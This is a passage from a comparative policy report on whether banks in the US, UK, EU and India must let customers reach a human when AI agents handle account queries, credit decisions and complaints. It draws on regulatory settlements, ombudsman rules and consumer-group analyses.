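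According to the CFPB, the order required Block to set up 24-hour customer service with live staff and to pay customers between $75 million and $120 million. Customers qualified for compensation for a freeze only if it lasted at least 14 days and the account held at least $25. Someone locked out for ten days would not have qualified on that ground, however much harm the freeze caused. The order came almost four years after Block opened a staffed phone line.

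In July 2026, 46 state attorneys general reached a further $45 million settlement with Block. The California Attorney General's *Consumers Were Left High and Dry* (2026) reports that Block must make a human available by phone for at least 13.5 hours a day and by live chat for at least 18. Block must also maintain support that can resolve account lockouts. These requirements are separate, so the person who answers the phone may not be able to unlock the account. Even so, the settlement comes closer to what the man needs than any of the general rules do.

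The settlement binds only Block. It requires the company to make the payments in the CFPB's order even if the agency's current leadership cancels that order, as it has done with orders against other firms. California's case relied partly on its false advertising law, because Block had told customers to phone a number that nobody answered. A bank that never promised a phone line would be harder to challenge under that law.

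In the UK, the FCA's guidance suggests that the man's bank will probably need a person for a problem like his, but it sets no deadline. He can also ask for a human review of the freeze under Article 22C, and the bank normally has a month to respond. Or he can make a complaint, which the bank has 15 business days to answer for many payment problems. If the bank does nothing, he can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which often takes months, or sue under data law.

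An EU customer could argue that the freeze is an automated decision under Article 22, but he might wait a month for the review. Article 16d might get him a person sooner, but only to explain the contract, and it may not cover an older account. The planned Payment Services Regulation would let him ask a person to help unblock his card or login, but the bank could take until after Monday to reassess the block. If the bank ignored him today, he would have to go to a data protection authority, a court or whatever complaints body his country has.

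In India, the consumer can phone the bank's principal nodal officer, who has no deadline to answer. If he complains, the bank normally has 30 days to answer. If he then goes to the RBI Ombudsman, the bank has another 15 days to respond, so six weeks could pass before the Ombudsman has the bank's response.

The eventual remedy is strong, however, because the RBI Ombudsman can order the bank to release his money and compensate him for losses such as a late-rent penalty. Once he accepts the award, the bank has 30 days to comply or appeal, according to the Reserve Bank of India. He would have no case if the bank had acted on a police order. The CFPB likewise excluded freezes requested by law enforcement from Block's compensation for frozen accounts.

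### What triggers the protection?

The four regimes differ mainly in what triggers protection for a customer. In the EU, the trigger is usually a decision or a contract. Customers there are best protected when a lender assesses their credit automatically, because the law then gives them a right to an explanation, a hearing and a review. They are least protected when a chatbot keeps giving useless answers about an existing account, because there may be no decision to challenge and no new contract to explain.

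The UK's Consumer Duty concerns outcomes, so it can apply to that useless chatbot even though nobody has made a decision. The ombudsman can also consider what was fair in the case. But a customer cannot simply invoke the Duty to get a person on the phone. Protection is weakest when someone needs help quickly and the bank believes its automated support is good enough.

In India, the consumer has to complain first. If a large bank rejects the complaint, it goes to a person automatically, so the consumer doesn't have to know that the right exists. None of the other three regimes does this. The system works best for a clear failure of service, such as a payment the bank should have refunded. It helps least when the consumer objects to a lending decision itself, or when the lender is too small to be required to have an internal ombudsman.

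US law mostly requires notices and investigations. It gives the most help to people who have fallen behind on a mortgage, who should get named staff they can call, and to people who can show that a firm missed a specific duty, who can often sue. It does least for someone who already knows why the bank said no and wants a person to reconsider the decision.

According to Stewart, a challenge to an algorithm can fail if the person lacks any of five things: reasons, evidence, somewhere to take the case, a standard for judging it, or a remedy. This helps explain why the four regimes can't be put in a single ranking. In the US, the woman gets reasons for the refusal but has nowhere short of a court to challenge it. In India, she has somewhere to take her complaint, but nobody who handles it can give her the loan. The man can take his case to the UK's ombudsman, but no rule sets a maximum wait to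 reach a person.

Darapaneni and colleagues rate individual recourse as strongest in the EU and weak at federal level in the US, and say that India offers only data rights. They do not rate the UK. For bank customers, their verdict on India is too harsh because it leaves out both ombudsmen. They also describe what remains of Colorado's AI law as a disclosure duty, although the law includes human review. They point out elsewhere that financial rules already governed credit decisions before lenders automated them, which is a good reason to be careful with general comparisons of AI law.

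Mills compares regulatory styles instead, describing the UK as outcomes-based, the EU as prescriptive for high-risk systems and the US as decentralised. His comparison excludes India. He finds no common consumer protection standards that would work across borders, and expects no international consensus on AI regulation by 2030.

NIPFP, a research institute under India's finance ministry, studied the EU, the UK, the US and Singapore and recommends mandatory human oversight for India. One of the US sources it drew on was an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Adopting the EU's right to a review would help a refused borrower more than oversight would, because the people overseeing a model may never look at her case.

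International bodies have recognised the problem but are not proposing a common right to reach a human. In an OECD survey of 60 jurisdictions, 21% of low- and middle-income jurisdictions named inadequate redress as a top risk, compared with 6% of high-income ones. These figures reflect officials' opinions, not counts of customers who failed to get help. The OECD also warns that fewer staff and more unreliable chatbots can leave customers without timely help. The eight actions it suggests for governments and regulators include clearer expectations for AI-enabled services and continued access for people who rely on in-person service, but not a general right to reach a human.

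## Can an AI agent with no route to a person comply?

In most cases, an AI agent can lawfully answer account questions on its own if the answers are correct. It cannot lawfully decide consumer credit in the UK or the EU unless applicants can get a person to review a refusal, and larger firms in India cannot let it reject complaints on its own. A bank that gave all three jobs to software and gave customers no way to reach a person would break the law in the UK, the EU and India. Under US federal law, legality would depend on which products the bank sold and whether its system left customers unable to get help.

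### From operator to observer

Mills judges how well UK rules work for each of the five human roles on his scale of AI autonomy. The last column covers the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime.

| Human's role | Example | How well the UK rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A call-centre worker sees suggested replies during a call | Well |
| Collaborator | A customer and a chatbot build a budget together | Well |
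| Consultant | AI recommends specialist lending decisions and underwriters guide the unusual ones | Well, if people really challenge the AI |
| Approver | AI renegotiates products and the customer approves the final terms | Consent and oversight become harder to show |
| Observer | AI resolves service requests and people check quality and complaints | Under pressure, because human control is hard to prove |

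The human in these examples is sometimes an employee and sometimes the customer. A bank could therefore truthfully say that a human approves every step when the only human involved is the customer.

The consultant role is also less clear than the others. Mills writes in one place that the AI recommends and the human decides, and in another that the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The difference matters to a refused borrower because the UK's right to human review may not apply if an underwriter made the decision, but probably does if the underwriter only gave guidance on difficult cases.

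Mills thinks full autonomy is "unlikely to sit well" with the current UK framework or with public attitudes. His consumer survey gives some support for the claim about public attitudes. In the survey, 36% of people said they would probably or definitely use AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. The share fell to 30% for AI that acted with permission each time, and to 20% for AI that acted alone within goals they had set. Mills also advises the FCA to stop at the approver level when it builds AI for its own supervisors.

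Even an observer is a person watching the results, so this scale has no level for a bank with no humans. Some firms told Mills they were working out how to build an "AI-native" financial company from scratch. No regulator appears to have documented a consumer bank that runs without staff.

### Four designs and their verdicts

Suppose a large bank uses an agent that generally works as intended. In the first three designs below, the bank has staff for other work, but customers cannot go to them for the task the agent handles. In the fourth, customers cannot reach staff for anything.

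| What the agent does | US | UK | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers account questions | Lawful if answers are timely and correct (Section 1034(c)) | Depends on whether it meets all customers' needs (Consumer Duty) | Depends on whether it is also selling a product (Article 16d) | Lawful, though RBI guidance may ask for a person |
| Decides credit | Lawful under federal law (Regulation B); Colorado requires review where commercially reasonable from 1 January 2027 | Unlawful (Article 22C) | Unlawful (GDPR Article 22; Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18) | Lawful, but contrary to RBI guidance if nobody can override it |
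| Closes complaints | Depends on the complaint (Regulations E and X) | Depends on whether it investigates impartially (DISP) | Depends on whether a rejection significantly affects the customer (GDPR Article 22) | Unlawful if it rejects any part of one (Internal Ombudsman Directions) |
| Does all three, with no human anywhere | Depends on the products and on harm to customers (Regulation X; ban on unfair practices) | Unlawful (Article 22C; DISP) | Unlawful (same rules as for credit) | Unlawful (both ombudsman schemes) |

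An agent that only answers questions is the easiest design to defend, but customers may also use it to report problems. Someone who types "What is this payment?" may want the name of a shop or may be reporting a theft. In the US, a report of theft triggers the duty to investigate under Regulation E, so a bank is in breach if its agent treats the report as a request for information. In the UK, a simple savings app might meet its customers' needs without staff, but a bank serving the general public probably could not.

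In the EU, an AI agent with no route to a person could lawfully tell an existing customer their balance but could break the law by explaining a new savings account to them. A national law, such as Spain's, may also give callers the right to reach a person whatever they are asking about.

For credit decisions, a UK lender could provide a route to a person with a qualified underwriter and a monitored inbox, if few enough people asked for one. An EU lender would also need an exception that allowed it to automate the decision.

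US law on complaints varies with the subject. An agent could investigate a wrong debit and send the result, but most appeals against a refused mortgage modification must go to staff who did not make the original decision. In the UK, an agent could fairly reject a complaint about a fee that the customer had plainly agreed to, but it would be harder for it to fairly reject a complaint about its own conduct. A customer complaining about an automated loan refusal could still ask for human review under Article 22C.

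India has the firmest rule on this question. An AI agent could resolve a complaint in full, unless the complaint was about the agent itself, but it could not issue a final rejection. At a smaller lender that does not need an internal ombudsman, software could send the rejection, and the customer would not reach a person until they went to the RBI Ombudsman's office.

The fourth design also breaks the UK requirement that a senior individual be responsible for complaints handling. In India, it would leave the bank with no principal nodal officer to represent it before the RBI Ombudsman.

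The answer is least certain in the US. A bank that collects mortgage payments would usually need staff for borrowers in arrears, but no general federal consumer rule would require a bank that offered only accounts and personal loans to let customers reach a person. Such a bank would still have to avoid unfair practices. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The CFPB applied that test to Block when Cash App customers could not get effective help with their accounts. An agent that reliably solved such problems would not cause comparable injury, so the Block case doesn't settle whether a bank could operate without any staff to help customers.

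### Could a good enough agent make the person unnecessary?

Suppose the man with the frozen account deals with a much better AI agent. On Friday evening it asks him about the unusual payment, checks his answer against his past spending and lifts the freeze within minutes. He doesn't need a person, and a bank that made him wait until Monday for a human reviewer would have served him worse.

A firm whose AI agent offers no route to a person has a serious argument that it complies wherever the law sets a result and lets the firm choose the method. Which? (2026), the UK consumer group, supports the Consumer Duty partly because it focuses on whether consumers got a good outcome rather than "whether they were served in a specific way". Which? also thinks AI might detect signs of vulnerability that staff miss, since many people do not recognise their own vulnerability or are too embarrassed to mention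 it. It suggests that if such tools become reliable, a firm that relies only on its employees' observations could fall short of the Duty. But it adds that the tools are unproven on a mass scale and may misread context or culture.

So an accurate, fast agent could satisfy Section 1034(c), Regulation E and much of the Consumer Duty. The argument is weaker for the cases the agent gets wrong. The agent has to recognise an error before it can reverse it, and if it misread the man's payslip once, it may misread it again. Mills notes that AI models can also give different answers to similar questions. A customer who asked three times might have the freeze lifted on the third attempt, though nothing about the case had changed, and another customer with the same facts might not get it lifted at all.

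To show that it gets good outcomes, a bank also has to know when it has failed a customer. The bank will have records of the customers whose problems the agent solved, but someone who closed the app in frustration and borrowed the rent from a relative may look the same in those records.

Where the law requires a person, an AI agent cannot comply on its own, however accurate it is. Both the GDPR and the UK's Article 22C give people a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", which here means the bank. The bank cannot meet that duty by using a second AI system or by having the customer approve the result. The right applies even if the first decision was correct. India's internal ombudsman must have held a senior post at another firm or a regulator, so software cannot fill the role.

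A right to contest a decision lets customers put forward facts the model never had, so it can be useful even if a lender's reviewers are less accurate than its model, as they may well be on some tasks. A lender that thinks the rule is outdated has to persuade legislators to change it. TheCityUK, a trade body that opposes prescriptive AI rules, still calls for clear points at which higher-risk decisions go to a human in its *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. It also acknowledges that vulnerable customers often rely more heavily on human contact.

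### The least a firm must build

Mills writes that firms need to know what the person "in the loop" is there to do, what that person sees and when they can step in, rather than just say that a person is there. A bank using one agent across all four jurisdictions would need a system with at least five parts, though each jurisdiction's law requires only some of them.

The agent first has to detect a request for a person. Some customers will ask for a human outright, but others will write that nobody is listening, that they can't pay the rent or that the bank has made a mistake about an old debt. The bank should escalate any message that could be a complaint, an error report or a challenge to a decision, even if the customer never uses those words. If the agent is unsure, it should pass the case on, because failing to do so may break the law and a needless handover takes the bank only a few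 minutes.

The bank can test how well the agent recognises requests by sending it messages with known requests hidden in them and counting how many it catches. The test should include the unusual cases that worry the Financial Ombudsman Service. The bank should also give customers a way to reach a person without going through the agent, such as a published phone number, in case the agent fails to recognise their requests.

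When a case moves to a human reviewer, the reviewer should receive the conversation, any documents the customer uploaded, the data behind the decision and a list of what the agent has already done. For the woman whose bank refused her a loan, this includes her proof of payment and the credit file entry it contradicts. An AI summary may save time, but the reviewer must be able to open the originals because the summary could repeat the mistake.

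The reviewer must have the power to change the result, whether by lifting a freeze, approving a loan, refunding a payment or reopening a complaint. A bank must send each case to someone who can take the relevant action, though no single employee needs the power to take them all. The law also limits who can serve as an internal ombudsman in India or review a mortgage appeal in the US.

A firm should also set its own deadlines for human review. The legal limits, mostly about a month, are too long to help someone locked out of their wages. The firm's deadlines should depend on how quickly the customer will be harmed, and should run from the first request rather than from when a reviewer opens the file. A bank that freezes accounts on Friday night needs somebody on duty then who can unfreeze them. If it cannot afford that, it could let the agent release enough money for rent and food while the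 case waits, where the law on fraud and money laundering permits.

Finally, the bank needs a log of when the customer asked, when the case reached a person, what that person looked at, what they decided and why. The log should also include the version of the AI model. Mills points out that models can change continuously and that firms often depend on systems they did not build. Six months later the bank may be unable to reproduce its agent's answer, so it has to rely on what it saved at the time. An auditor could also use the log to find customers who asked for a person and never reached one.

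These requirements still allow an agent to give routine answers and take easily reversed actions without a person's approval. Mills expects firms to set roughly this limit on automation.

### When the customer has an AI agent too

Customers are beginning to use their own AI agents. Mills reports that Robinhood and Public, two US investment platforms, let customers connect an agent that trades according to criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets customers' agents spend on a credit card.

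Suppose the woman has her own agent challenge the loan refusal. It sends her proof of payment to the bank, whose agent rejects it. The two agents exchange messages all night, and at some point hers requests a human review. She is asleep at the time, so it is not obvious that she has asked for anything.

If a customer authorised an AI agent to pursue the matter, its request for a human review should arguably count as hers. The agent is a tool, like an email program, and the right to a review belongs to her whichever tool sends the request. A bank that ignored every request written by software would risk denying the right to people who had validly exercised it. If the bank doubts that a request is genuine, it can check with the customer.

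A bank may have good reason to refuse an AI agent's request. Mills notes that the UK has no register of AI agent operators and no requirement to verify an agent's identity, so a bank cannot readily tell a customer's agent from an impersonator. This is a particular problem when an account is frozen, because the agent asking the bank to release the money could belong to the account holder or to the criminal whose payment triggered the freeze.

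An AI agent cannot itself formally represent a complainant, at least in the UK and India. Which? explains that AI agents are not legal persons under UK law, so the people or companies that deploy and control them remain responsible. India's ombudsman scheme requires a complainant's authorised representative to be a person. An agent can still help the woman write her complaint and gather the evidence, and she can send it in her own name. If the RBI calls a conciliation meeting, she or a human representative will have to attend.

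A company that offers complaint-handling agents might be able to act as the representative where the rules accept companies. In the UK, it may then need FCA authorisation as a claims management firm, and the Financial Ombudsman Service could charge it the fees that other professional representatives pay.

Using an agent could also weaken the customer's position in the dispute itself. Under Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act, a credit card company can be liable when a shop fails to deliver what the customer paid for. Which? warns that a card company might refuse such a claim if an AI shopping agent stood between the customer and the shop. A bank might also argue that a scam victim who let an agent make payments was grossly negligent and should not be refunded. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and Which? wants regulators to clarify how the scam rules apply.

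Mills expects some complaints to become exchanges between agents, and suggests that these could settle problems before a full complaint arises. But if the woman's agent writes to a UK bank that its mistake has cost her money, that message may already be a complaint, which would start the bank's deadline to respond. Mills also says such systems must be able to pass complex or sensitive cases to people, but he does not specify in his report which side's agent should decide that a case has become complex. The safest rule for a firm is to escalate when either agent asks.

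He recommends that the FCA set minimum conditions for agents acting on behalf of consumers, including proof of what the customer has authorised, within what limits, and how they can withdraw permission. These conditions would help a bank establish whose request it had received. Until liability is clearer, he expects firms to make customers confirm each step. Confirmation by the customer would not meet the bank's duty to provide a human reviewer.

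If the agents cannot agree, a UK consumer can take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, where a person will decide it. She normally has six months from the bank's final response to do so. If the bank sends that response only to her agent, and the agent files it without telling her, she could lose much of that time before she learns that the bank has rejected her complaint. A bank should therefore send its final response to the customer as well as to her agent.
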